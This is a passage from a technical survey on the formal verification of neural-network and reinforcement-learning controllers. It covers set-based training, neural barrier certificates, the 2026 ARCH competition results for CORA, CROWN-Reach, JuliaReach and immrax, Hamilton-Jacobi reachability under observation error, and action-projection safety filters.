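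SA-SC also needs much more memory because the replay buffer stores whole action sets. In the navigation task, a set with 102 generators takes 206 numbers to store, compared with two for an ordinary action, and the buffer can hold up to a million transitions.

No existing tool could compute reachable sets for Hopper, so Wendl and colleagues tested agents on it only with attacks, running 200 trajectories with random noise and 50 under the MAD attack. The worst results of the SA-PC agents were better than those of agents trained at single points, even without noise. These results suggest that the training scales to harder systems, but they are not guarantees. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) later applied the idea to policies that receive camera images.

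Every trained agent needs a separate closed-loop verification to be certified, even on small tasks. The training loss contains only the value at the centre of the set and a penalty on the set's size, and neither term measures how a perturbed trajectory evolves over several steps.

That verification requires known dynamics. To limit the mismatch with the real system, Wendl and colleagues point to methods that identify a model whose reachable sets contain all recorded measurements. As with CAROL's learned model, there is no guarantee that the identified model is accurate in states absent from the recordings.

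### When zero loss is a proof

In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026), Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues from the same group apply set-based training to a problem in which the loss itself is a certificate. They keep the system fixed and train a boundary that it cannot cross, whereas Harapanahalli and Coogan, discussed earlier, fixed a polytope and trained the controller to keep the system inside it.

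A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- B is zero or negative at every initial state.
- Wherever B is zero, it decreases as the system moves.

To become unsafe, a trajectory would have to cross from negative to positive values of B, which the third condition rules out. The proof holds for any length of time, provided the system stays within the region of states that the model covers.

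For example, let the state x change at the rate −x. The system starts in [−1, 1], and the states in [2, 3] are unsafe. The function B = x − 1.5 is at least 0.5 on the unsafe set and at most −0.5 on the initial set. At x = 1.5, where B is zero, B changes at a rate of −1.5. All three conditions hold, so the system is safe.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues represent B with a neural network. They pass the unsafe and initial sets through it as zonotopes and penalise any part of the output enclosure that has the wrong sign. If training started with B = x − 0.5 in the example, its largest value on the initial set would be 0.5, which would be the penalty for the second condition. When all the penalties reach zero, the enclosures prove the three conditions for every state, and training can stop.

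The third condition takes the most work, because the states at which B is zero change after every update. The algorithm splits the state space into pieces and discards every piece in which the enclosure of B excludes zero. On each remaining piece, it encloses the gradient of B and the direction of the system's motion. The inner product of these two enclosures encloses the rate at which B changes.

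Earlier tools usually train a candidate on sampled states and then give it to a separate verifier. If the verifier finds a counterexample, training starts again. Kranzlmüller and colleagues compared their method with two such tools, FOSSIL and SynNBC, and with PRoTECT, which constructs polynomial certificates by optimisation. They used 13 benchmarks, with ten random initialisations for each. The table gives average times in seconds for six of the benchmarks, with success rates for FOSSIL where they fell below 100 per cent. A dash means the tool failed.

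| Benchmark | State variables | Set-based | FOSSIL | PRoTECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peruffo | 6 | 3.1 | 12.2 (70%) | 7.7 |
| Peruffo | 8 | 1.0 | 47.7 (80%) | 67.8 |
| Darboux | 2 | 5.2 | 5.7 (90%) | – |
| Lyapunov | 3 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 16.9 |
| Exponential | 2 | 19.0 | 0.1 | – |
| Ratschan | 9 | 1.1 | 1.6 | – |

Set-based training succeeded in every run on all 13 benchmarks, which no other tool did. FOSSIL was faster on four benchmarks, including the exponential system, where it was almost 200 times as fast, although the paper describes it as consistently slower.

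The good results in high dimensions come from very simple certificates. On eight of the 13 benchmarks, including all those with more than three state variables, the network has a single linear layer, so B is a linear function and the boundary is flat. The other five use small networks with at most ten neurons per hidden layer.

In a further test on the four-variable Peruffo system, the linear certificate succeeded in every run, but a network with two hidden layers of five neurons succeeded in only 30 to 50 per cent. On the exponential system, the linear certificate always failed, and the success of larger networks depended on how finely the algorithm split the state space. The perfect success rate therefore depends partly on settings chosen separately for each benchmark.

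The benchmarks describe each system with one fixed equation, without a separate policy or observation error. One could include a policy that acts continuously by passing each piece of the boundary, enlarged by ε, through the policy network. The third condition would then have to hold for every action in the resulting set. Kranzlmüller and colleagues did not test this extension, and larger action sets would make the condition harder to prove.

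## Four verification tools on twelve control benchmarks in 2026

Set-based training makes a policy easier to verify, but a verification tool still has to find the proof. The ARCH competition tests these tools every year on a shared set of control problems. For the 2026 edition, Sasaki and colleagues report results for four tools run on the same server: CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax. The 12 benchmarks contain 23 problems, because some have several controllers or starting conditions.

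The organisers do not rank the tools. The teams tuned their settings for individual problems, and some teams list no result for certain problems. The tools also use different programming languages, so small differences in running time mean little.

### The sets each tool carries

CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, like the closed-loop algorithm described earlier. Before it attempts a proof, it simulates random runs. If a run breaks the specification, CORA encloses that run with reachability analysis, because an ordinary simulation contains numerical errors and cannot prove the violation by itself.

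JuliaReach encloses the network's output with zonotopes and the system's motion with Taylor models. When its enclosures are too coarse, it splits the initial set into boxes, and it needed 240 of them for TORA with a ReLU policy.

CROWN-Reach also uses Taylor models for the motion, but it bounds the network between linear functions. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) explains the combination. Passing a linear Taylor model directly through a network approximates each layer separately, and the errors accumulate. CROWN works backwards from the output, much as CARRL's bounds do, so it takes the later layers into account.

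The method in that paper also gives the upper and lower bounds the same slope. The network's output is then a linear function of the state plus an error interval. This is again a linear Taylor model, so it preserves the link between state and action. Sharing a slope can loosen a bound. For a ReLU with inputs in [−1, 1], the lower line could otherwise be 0, but with a shared slope of 0.5 it is 0.5x, which falls to −0.5 at x = −1.

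If the bounds are inconclusive, CROWN-Reach splits the initial set and analyses the parts in parallel. It builds on the verifier α,β-CROWN, which can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). The competition server's specification lists a 64-core processor but no graphics processor.

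immrax carries boxes or polytopes given by inequalities. It treats the limits of the set as variables in a larger differential equation. Suppose x changes at the rate −x + w, with w in [−0.1, 0.1]. The lower limit l then changes at the rate −l − 0.1 and the upper limit u at the rate −u + 0.1. A single trajectory of this larger system encloses every trajectory of the original one, which helps explain why some of immrax's proofs take only hundredths of a second.

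### Where the results differ

The table covers the ten problems that best show the differences between the tools. A number is the time in seconds for a proof of the full problem. "Part" means the tool proved the property only for a smaller initial set, and a dash means it has no listed result.

| Problem | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
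| TORA, ReLU policy | 4 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 | – |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 | refuted |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 4 | unknown | 67 | 825 | – |
| Attitude control | 6 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | unclear |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | part | – |
| Navigation, standard | 4 | 412 | 135 | unknown | – |
| Navigation, set-trained | 4 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | – | part | – |
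| CartPole | 4 | part | unknown | – | – |

On the other 13 problems, all tools with a listed result reached the same verdict, proving six and refuting seven. Together, the tools settled every problem except docking and CartPole.

The original tables do not use the label "part", and the teams record partial proofs differently from one another. CORA's team marks its CartPole result "verified", with an asterisk for the smaller initial set. JuliaReach's team marks its quadrotor and docking results "unknown", although the tool also proved both properties for smaller sets. Counting the verified entries would therefore favour CORA.

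The quadrotor shows the advantage of polynomial zonotopes most clearly. Its policy has to bring the vehicle to a given altitude and keep it there, starting with an uncertainty of ±0.4 in each of three position coordinates and three velocities. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove it only for initial ranges one hundredth as wide.

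The order is reversed on the double pendulum, where CORA returned "unknown" but CROWN-Reach succeeded with 225 parts and JuliaReach with 72. This benchmark's two controllers have misleading names. The tools proved the "less robust" controller safe and the "more robust" one unsafe, but the "more robust" one had to keep the pendulum within tighter limits.

Some proofs cover less than the full specification. In VerticalCAS, a benchmark on aircraft collision avoidance, the network issues an advisory every second, and the pilot can often choose among three accelerations. The specification requires safety for every choice, but the tools assume that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together. Neither proof covers all the pilot's choices. Even the second assumption may not be the worst case, because a different acceleration now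 can lead to a worse advisory later.

JuliaReach's proof for the unicycle, a simple model of a car with a small disturbance in its acceleration, treats the disturbance as an unknown constant. The proof therefore doesn't cover disturbances that change over time, just as a single factor for all sensor readings wouldn't cover errors of opposite sign.

### Few of the controllers come from reinforcement learning

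Sasaki and colleagues describe the training of most controllers. Only docking and navigation use reinforcement learning.

| Origin of the controller | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | docking, navigation (both controllers) |
| Predictive control | cruise control, unicycle, TORA with a ReLU policy |
| Imitation of recorded actions or a known controller | single pendulum, double pendulum, airplane, attitude control |
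| Not stated | TORA with sigmoid and tanh policies, VerticalCAS, quadrotor, CartPole |

Predictive control uses a model to plan several steps ahead, applies the first action of the plan, and then plans again. For the unicycle, the network learned to reproduce the actions of such a controller.

Only three of the competition's controllers were trained by reinforcement learning, so it is better evidence about neural network controllers in general than about reinforcement learning policies. Two of the three were hard to verify: no tool could verify the docking controller in full, and the standard navigation controller took minutes. Three controllers are too few to show that reinforcement learning causes the difficulty, especially since the docking network is also among the largest, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. No network in the competition has more than a thousand neurons.

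### Navigation: the same task with two policies

In the navigation task, a robot starts in a small square around the point (3, 3) and must be in a square around the origin after 6 seconds. An obstacle fills the square from 1 to 2 in both coordinates, on the straight line between start and goal. The policy chooses a new action every 0.2 seconds, so a verification tool has to pass an enclosure through the network 30 times without letting it grow into the obstacle.

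As in the earlier test by Wendl and colleagues, the set-trained policy was much faster to verify than the standard one. CORA took 2.3 seconds instead of 412, and CROWN-Reach took 22 seconds instead of 135. CORA had to split the initial set repeatedly for the standard policy. CROWN-Reach used 640 parts for that policy and 25 for the set-trained one.

JuliaReach again verified only the set-trained policy. immrax also proved that policy safe, using 225 parts, but has no listed result for the standard one. This is further evidence that set-based training helps tools other than CORA, because immrax used polytopes and CROWN bounds instead of zonotopes. But the benchmark has only one policy from each type of training.

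In the 2024 edition, CORA stopped after 8.4 seconds without proving the property for the standard policy, although its simulations found no violation (Manzanas Lopez et al., *ARCH-COMP24 AINNCS*). A year later, CORA proved the property by splitting the initial set.

### Docking: a narrow margin from the start

The docking benchmark describes one spacecraft approaching another in orbit. Its state contains the relative position (x, y) in metres and the relative velocity (vₓ, vᵧ) in metres per second. The motion is linear:

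dvₓ/dt = 3n²x + 2nvᵧ + uₓ/m,

dvᵧ/dt = −2nvₓ + uᵧ/m,

where n = 0.001027 is the orbital rate in radians per second, m = 12 kg is the mass and u is the thrust. The policy updates the thrust once a second. For 40 seconds, the spacecraft must obey a speed limit that tightens as it gets closer:

√(vₓ² + vᵧ²) ≤ 0.2 + 2n√(x² + y²).

Both position coordinates start between 70 and 106 metres, and both velocity components between −0.28 and 0.28 m/s, so the highest possible starting speed is 0.396 m/s. That is 0.007 m/s below the speed limit at the nearest starting position, (70, 70), which is 0.403 m/s. A spacecraft that headed straight for its target from there at the highest starting speed, without thrust, would break the limit after about 11 seconds.

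CORA ran for 95 seconds and returned "unknown" because its reachable set exploded, although the simulated trajectories looked stable. JuliaReach proved the property after halving the range of initial velocities. Halving the range raised the smallest initial margin to 0.205 m/s, 28 times its original value. CROWN-Reach and immrax have no listed result.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit, the only specification of its kind in the competition. That does not fully explain CORA's failure, since an exploding reachable set would also violate a linear limit. The nonlinear limit is also simple to check on a box, by comparing the highest speed in the box with the limit at its closest position. The wide initial set, the large tanh network and the narrow margin probably all contribute.

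Other researchers have changed the task or the controller to make verification easier. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) describes a docking policy designed for verification. Its hidden layers have 20 neurons instead of 256 and use ReLU, which more verification tools support, instead of tanh. The spacecraft starts within 5 metres of its target instead of 150, so the result does not solve the competition's problem.

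Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use a policy that divides the state space into boxes and assigns one fixed action to each, so the verifier does not need to enclose the output of a network. If the reachable set includes an unsafe state, their algorithm looks for other actions, going back to earlier steps when it is too late to avoid the violation. It then changes the policy only in the affected boxes.

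This method repaired unsafe controllers for a two-dimensional docking task, cruise control and a car. Its proofs apply to the repaired controllers, not to the competition's docking network.

### CartPole: five hundred decisions

CartPole requires the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity to stay within ±0.001 between 8 and 10 seconds after the start. The initial position and angle each lie within ±0.1, and both initial velocities within ±0.05.

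The policy acts every 0.02 seconds, so it makes 500 decisions in 10 seconds, compared with 30 for navigation and 40 for docking. Each decision can add approximation error to the enclosure. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that most tools fail because of this high control frequency.

CORA took 227 seconds to prove the property with every initial range cut to 40 per cent of its original width. In four dimensions, the smaller set has 2.6 per cent of the original volume. Covering the full set would take 81 boxes of this size, three along each coordinate. If CORA verified every box in the same time, the proof would take about five hours on one machine. But the outer boxes start further from the goal and may be harder to verify.

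CROWN-Reach returned "unknown" after 6.5 seconds on the problem labelled "Balancing" in its 2026 table. The corresponding row in the 2024 report is labelled "CartPole". JuliaReach and immrax list no result for this problem.

### Continuous feedback changes the system

Three tools proved the single pendulum safe and immrax refuted its safety, but both verdicts can be correct because immrax analyzed a different system. The benchmark's policy chooses an action every 0.05 seconds and holds it until the next one. immrax does not support this, so it assumes that the network reacts continuously to the state.

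The pendulum starts at an angle between 1 and 1.175 radians and must stay between 0 and 1 from half a second onwards. With continuous feedback, a simulation from the upper corner of the initial set violates this requirement. The same network can pass or fail depending on how often it updates the control input, so immrax's proofs on other benchmarks do not necessarily apply to a digital controller.

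For attitude control, which steers a rigid body's orientation, immrax's result is unclear because the table lists it as refuted but the text describes a successful verification.

### Little changed from 2025 to 2026

The 2025 edition, described in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), used the same benchmarks and hardware. None of the four returning tools changed its verdict on any problem. A fifth tool, NNV, proved the set-trained navigation policy safe in 405 seconds in 2025 but did not take part in 2026.

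The main change was in JuliaReach's speed, after its developers rewrote the libraries for Taylor models. The table compares its times in seconds with those in the 2025 results.

| Problem | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 2,399 | 825 |
| TORA, ReLU policy | 232 | 66 |
| Unicycle | 16.3 | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | 11.1 | 4.1 |
| Attitude control | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Navigation, set-trained | 5.2 | 7.6 |

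JuliaReach became slower on the last two problems. The faster code did not settle any new problems, which suggests that conservative enclosures limit the tools more than running time does.

### When the policy sees an uncertain state

All 12 benchmarks vary the initial state but give the policy exact observations. The competition's proofs therefore do not cover a new sensor error at every decision, even for the set-trained navigation policy, whereas the verified returns of Wendl and colleagues do.

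Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) address observation error directly in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. They study policies that act on an estimate x + e of the true state x. An adversary chooses the error e at every moment, within a fixed bound for each coordinate.

Their method works backwards from the unsafe states. It computes a function V(x, t), the smallest safety margin the system will have from time t onwards if it is in state x at time t and the adversary plays as well as possible. The margin can be the distance to the unsafe region, counted as negative inside it. If V is positive at the start, the system is safe.

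In a small invented example, the state x changes at the rate x + u, the policy is u = −2(x + e), where e is the observation error, and states with x ≥ 1 are unsafe. If the error can be up to 0.6, the adversary always makes the reading 0.6 too low, and x changes at the rate −x + 1.2. This pushes every state above about 0.66 into the unsafe region within one second, and every state above about −0.28 within two seconds. If the error is at most 0.4, the rate at x = 1 is at most −0.2, so no state below 1 ever becomes unsafe.

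In general, V is the solution to a Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation, which Lin and colleagues solve numerically on a grid of states. At each grid point, the adversary picks the error that lowers V fastest. The method can find this error exactly for a simple policy. For a neural network, it uses α,β-CROWN to compute a box of possible actions at each grid point and lets the adversary choose any action in the box. These action bounds are sound but conservative. A strict proof would also need a bound on the numerical error of the grid calculation.

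In one of the two case studies, an aircraft follows the centre line of a runway. A network estimates its position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns them into a steering command. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated images and set the error bounds to cover a chosen share of them. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds when the bounds cover up to 99.68 per cent of the errors. At 99.7 per cent, the original controller was unsafe, but a version with different settings was still safe.

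The other case study is a rover driving in the dark, controlled by a network that imitates a predictive controller. The rover's position error grows by 0.1 metres per second until it switches on its headlights, which resets the error but uses energy. The method computes how long the rover can safely drive without light. For the original predictive controller, the researchers also simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from every grid point, but the simulations missed many of the unsafe starting states.

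Lin and colleagues then compared their method with NNV on a rover with a fixed error of up to 0.5 metres in each position coordinate and 0.1 radians in its heading. Each method computed a set of starting states from which a collision might occur. A smaller set is better because it leaves more states that the method can certify.

| Time horizon | Hamilton-Jacobi | NNV | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.9 |
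| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.8 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.2 |

The volumes are in square metres times radians. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the Hamilton-Jacobi method took about 27 seconds on one graphics processor. NNV wrapped its sets in boxes after every step, which discards dependencies, so the comparison does not show that the Hamilton-Jacobi method would be tighter than CORA's polynomial zonotopes.

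The grid also limits the method to systems with few state variables. At 100 points per variable, it needs a million points for the rover's three variables and would need 10²⁴ for the quadrotor's 12. CORA verified the quadrotor in 33 seconds, but only for one initial set and with exact observations.

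## Correcting unsafe actions with polynomial zonotopes

A policy that no tool can verify may still be usable if something else prevents its mistakes. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) puts a filter between the policy and the system. If the filter can prove a proposed action safe for a short time ahead, the action goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the filter applies the closest action that it can prove safe. This correction, called action projection, requires no proof about the policy, so the policy can be a network of any size.

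A simpler filter would replace an unsafe action with a fixed emergency action. The emergency action can differ so much from the one the agent proposed that the agent never finishes its task.

### One reachable set for all actions

Kochdumper and colleagues compute a single reachable set for all allowed actions, because it would take too long for the filter to compute one for the proposed action and then for each alternative until it found a safe one. As in the closed-loop algorithm, the action becomes an extra state variable that stays constant, but its starting set contains every allowed action instead of the policy's outputs.

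If the allowed actions form a zonotope with centre c_u and generators G_u, each action has the form u = c_u + G_u α. The reachable set at time t is then a polynomial zonotope with centre c, dependent terms mᵢ(α)gᵢ and independent terms βⱼqⱼ. The factors α describe the action, and β covers disturbances and approximation errors. Fixing α leaves a small zonotope that contains every state the chosen action can lead to.

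The paper's example has two state variables, two actions and a disturbance w of at most 0.01:

dx₁/dt = 4 + 2x₂u₁ + w, dx₂/dt = 1.7 + u₁u₂.

The system starts at (0, 0) and runs for one second. The allowed actions are u₁ = −0.5 + 0.5α₁ and u₂ = 1 + α₂, and the final states are

x₁ = 3.4 + 0.34α₁ + 0.25α₂ − 0.49α₁α₂ + 0.25α₁² + 0.25α₁²α₂ + 0.1β,

x₂ = 1.2 + 0.5α₁ − 0.5α₂ + 0.5α₁α₂.

Suppose the policy proposes (−0.35, 1), which corresponds to α = (0.3, 0). Substituting these values gives x₁ = 3.52 ± 0.1 and x₂ = 1.35, without another reachability analysis.

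*Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets* (Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff, 2019) proves that this substitution is sound. In n dimensions, the number of operations grows with n² for the substitution and with n⁵ for a new reachability analysis. But the substitution is more conservative, because its error term must cover all actions at once. In the example, the disturbance can move x₁ by only 0.01 in one second, so most of the ±0.1 is approximation error.

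### How other sets lose the link

Boxes and polytopes given by inequalities have no factors, so the reachable set doesn't show which action led to which state. In a polytope given by its corners, each point is a weighted average of the corners, and the weights are similar to factors. But nonlinear functions don't preserve these weights. In an example from Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff, the point 2 in the interval [−1, 3] has weights 0.25 and 0.75. The function 2x² maps the interval to [0, 18], where the same weights give 13.5 instead of the correct value, 8.

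Ordinary zonotopes keep only the linear part of the link, so they must treat a term such as α₁α₂ as an unknown error, even though the filter sets both factors.

### From obstacles to constraints

Let an obstacle be the polytope { x : Ax ≤ b }. A state lies outside it if at least one of the inequalities fails. An action therefore avoids the obstacle at a given time if, for at least one row aₗ of A,

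aₗ·c + Σᵢ mᵢ(α) aₗ·gᵢ − Σⱼ |aₗ·qⱼ| > bₗ.

The last sum on the left is the largest shift towards the obstacle that the independent factors can cause. Only α remains unknown, so each face of the obstacle gives one polynomial inequality for the action's factors.

In the example, a state is unsafe if 4x₁ + x₂ ≥ 14 and x₁ + 4x₂ ≥ 8. An action is safe if it satisfies either

1.86α₁ + 0.5α₂ − 1.46α₁α₂ + α₁² + α₁²α₂ ≤ −1.2

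or

2.34α₁ − 1.75α₂ + 1.51α₁α₂ + 0.25α₁² + 0.25α₁²α₂ ≤ −0.3.

The proposed action makes the left side of the first inequality 0.65 and the left side of the second 0.72, so the filter has to correct the action.

A full check covers the whole planning period, which the reachability algorithm divides into short intervals. Every pair of a time interval and an obstacle that might collide adds its own list of inequalities. With αₚ for the proposed action, the problem is:

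minimise ‖α − αₚ‖²

subject to

- every factor in α lies in [−1, 1],
- for every such pair, at least one inequality in its list holds.

The solver uses binary variables to select an inequality from each list, which makes this a mixed-integer problem. If the safe actions form a convex set, the solver doesn't need these variables.

The nearest safe point in the example is about α = (0.01, 0.19), which corresponds to the action (−0.49, 1.19). The paper gives (0.04, 0.2), which slightly violates the second inequality, perhaps because of rounded coefficients. The expanded form of the problem also has −b where the paper's definition requires +b. With −b, the unsafe proposed action in the example would be accepted as safe, but the paper uses the correct sign when it works through the example.

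"Nearest" here means nearest in the factors. Distances between actions are different, because one unit of α₁ changes u₁ by 0.5 while one unit of α₂ changes u₂ by 1. The safe action nearest to the original action is about (−0.54, 1.07).

### A faster linear version

Nonlinear mixed-integer problems can take too long to solve while a robot is moving. Kochdumper and colleagues therefore offer a linear version, which encloses the reachable set in an ordinary zonotope and minimises the sum of the absolute changes in α. Any action that satisfies the linear version's constraints also satisfies the original ones.

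In the example, the linear version is less accurate because it has to use the worst value for every product and square. The second inequality becomes 2.34α₁ − 1.75α₂ ≤ −2.31, and the first no longer has a solution. The nearest action is now (−0.99, 1), which differs from the proposed action by 0.64, compared with 0.24 for the polynomial version.

Grouping similar constraints also saves time. In the paper's example, the constraints 1.1α₁ + 0.7α₁α₂ ≤ 0.3 and 1.3α₁ + 0.5α₁α₂ ≤ 0.3 become the single, stricter constraint 1.2α₁ + 0.6α₁α₂ ≤ 0.1.

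The filter can also load reachable sets computed in advance. Each stored set starts from a region of states, and at run time the filter sets the factors to the values that match the current state. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of state variables, but some variables don't need to be divided. For example, a car moves the same way wherever it is, so the same set works for all positions.

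### Which errors the guarantee covers

The proof covers every disturbance within a given bound. To include measurement error, the filter starts from all states consistent with the measurement and represents the error with independent factors. If the factors were dependent, the solver could optimize over the error as well as the action, and could then accept an action that is safe only for some errors.

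A robot's shape adds further variables, because no part of its body may touch an obstacle. Treating the shape as an error would be very conservative, so Kochdumper and colleagues eliminate these variables from the constraints. Their printed example of this step is wrong. It starts from the condition that

α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₁²α₃ ≤ 1.5

for every α₃ in [−1, 1]. The left side is largest at α₃ = 1, so the condition is equivalent to α₁² + α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0.5. The paper instead requires this sum to be at least 0.5, together with a second condition. This rejects α₁ = α₂ = 0, which is safe, and accepts α₁ = α₂ = 1, which is not. The journal version, Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2023), repeats the example. A program that followed it would not be sound, and three of the four experiments include the robot's shape. The absence of collisions in these experiments suggests that the program does something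 else, but does not prove it.

### When the filter finds no safe action

The basic guarantee covers only the planning period, so the filter can approve an action that is safe until then but leaves no safe action afterwards. Suppose a car drives towards a wall 9 metres away at 10 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s². The filter plans 0.8 seconds ahead and makes a new plan every 0.4 seconds. It approves driving on at constant speed because the car covers only 8 metres in 0.8 seconds. At the next decision, the wall is 5 metres away, but the car needs 6.25 metres to stop.

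Kochdumper and colleagues describe two remedies. A separate fail-safe planner can take over when the filter finds nothing, or the filter can accept only plans that end in a safe stop. With the second remedy, if the filter later finds no new plan, the system completes the old one and stops. In the example, driving on for 0.4 seconds and then braking would take 10.25 metres, so the filter would reject this plan at the start. Of the four test tasks, the paper describes such a stop only for the three-dimensional quadrotor.

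The system also keeps moving while the solver runs. For a strict guarantee, the controller has to reserve a fixed amount of time for solving, predict all states the system can reach in that time, and plan from those states. If the solver misses the deadline, the system continues with the previous safe plan or performs a fail-safe manoeuvre.

### Four tasks

The table gives the average time for solving the projection problem.

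| Task | State variables | Planning period | Stored sets | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small racecar (real vehicle) | 5 | 2 s | 5 | 0.14 s |
| Driving in traffic | 4 | 0.8 s | 60 | 0.043 s |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 0.5 s | 256 | 0.004 s |
| 3D quadrotor | 10 | 3 s | 1 | not reported |

The racecar drove at up to 0.5 m/s on a track that differed slightly from its four training maps. It hit an obstacle without the filter, but avoided it and reached its goal when the filter was on. This is the only task for which the paper specifies a measurement error, of up to about 6 centimetres in position. The bounds were chosen to cover recordings of the real car, so the guarantee holds only if the car never behaves worse than it did in those recordings.

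The driving task used 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. The policy alone caused 10 collisions and reached its goal in 1,907 scenarios. With the filter, there were no collisions, and the car reached its goal in 1,925. Grouping constraints reduced the solving time to 0.035 seconds, but the car reached its goal in one fewer scenario. The filter predicts every movement that traffic rules allow other vehicles to make, so the guarantee doesn't cover drivers who break those rules.

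On the 2D quadrotor, the reference path runs partly through a forbidden region. Kochdumper and colleagues trained one agent without constraints, one with a penalty for violations and one with the filter. The agents without constraints and with the filter converged after about 400,000 training steps, while the agent with the penalty needed 2 million and still entered the forbidden region afterwards. Only the agent with the filter never violated a constraint during training. The paper shows rewards for this task only as curves and gives no rewards for the other three tasks.

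On the 3D quadrotor, the researchers compared their filter with *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (2020), which looks for a safe action by random sampling. Both filtered the same policy in 100 simulated tunnels with random obstacles, and both intervened in 5,078 of 5,760 steps, or 88 per cent. The new filter's average correction was 1.13 m/s, only 7 per cent smaller than the 1.22 m/s for RTS, and the paper does not report how often the quadrotor got through the tunnel. The calculation uses a simplified model of the planned path, so a guarantee for the quadrotor itself would need a bound on how far it strays from that path.

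### Training behind a filter

A filter protects the system during training but hides information from the agent. If only actions up to 1 are safe, the filter changes both 1.1 and 5 to 1. Both proposals then earn the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer the smaller mistake. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* and compare its effects on two ways of training.

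One way to train a policy with a safety filter is to treat the filter as part of the environment, so the critic has to learn its effects from experience. Another is to make the filter the last layer of the policy and compute gradients through it. Aliasing, where the filter maps different proposed actions to the same safe action, did more harm in the second case. If changing the proposed action from 5 to 4.9 doesn't change the filtered action, the gradient is zero. The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. With suitable remedies, training through the filter matched or outperformed the other approach in a range of environments.

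Their analysis assumes that the safe actions form a convex set, which is often false near an obstacle. If a car has to steer at least 0.1 to the left or right to avoid one, the correction changes a proposed steering action of 0.01 to 0.1 and one of −0.01 to −0.1. A tiny change in the observation can therefore send the car around the other side of the obstacle, although both routes are safe.

### Certifying the policy or filtering its actions

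A certificate for a policy applies to only one set of weights, so retraining invalidates it. The filter's guarantee, by contrast, holds for any policy whose actions have the form the filter expects, such as two constant values per plan. It holds even if the policy's observations are completely wrong, as long as the filter's estimate of the state stays within its error bound. If the policy and the filter rely on the same sensor, however, that bound also limits the errors in the policy's observations.

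The filter also avoids a difficulty of long closed-loop proofs because it starts again from a new measurement at each decision. The CartPole benchmark in the previous section, by contrast, requires an enclosure that remains usable over 500 decisions.

The filter needs a model, a state estimate, a description of the obstacles and enough computing power for as long as the system runs, whereas a certified policy needs only its network. Solving the mixed-integer problem is NP-hard in general, so a crowded scene may take much longer than the averages above. The filter's guarantee also does not cover reward, so a policy that needs correcting in 88 per cent of steps may be safe but perform its task badly.

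Some filters replace the computed constraints with learned ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) trains a critic to predict whether the system will stay safe over a given horizon, and corrects actions whose predicted safety falls below a margin. If the critic's error exceeds that margin, an unsafe action can go uncorrected.

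## Policies that see camera images: bounds with a stated probability

The safety filter of the previous section needs a state estimate with bounded error, but many robots pass camera images straight to the policy. An 84 × 84 greyscale image has 7,056 inputs, while the largest system in the 2026 verification competition had 12 state variables. A zonotope needs one generator for each uncertain pixel just to represent the input, and splitting the input set along so many coordinates is infeasible. Image policies also use deep encoders, and every layer can add approximation error.

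A box of pixel errors also describes most camera changes badly. For example, a row of six pixels might have values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, where 0 is black and 1 is white. If the camera turns slightly and the edge moves by one pixel, the row becomes 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. One pixel has changed by 1, so ε must be 1, and the box then contains every possible row, even though a single number, the camera's angle, describes the change.

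### A network in place of the camera

A closed-loop proof also requires knowing which image the camera produces in each state, and no formula gives this. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, train a network to generate the image from the state, then verify the loop with this network in place of the camera. The initial uncertainty is therefore over two to four state variables instead of thousands of pixels.

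The tests used four controllers trained by reinforcement learning, with 96 × 96 images and 20 time steps. On average, the image network and the controller together caused 67 to 78 per cent of the conservatism, and the dynamics caused the rest. The two tightest verifiers took about one to fifteen minutes for each box of initial states. With a faster verifier and 800 seconds of computing time, the method settled 92 per cent of the initial set for CartPole, but only 44 per cent for a braking car.

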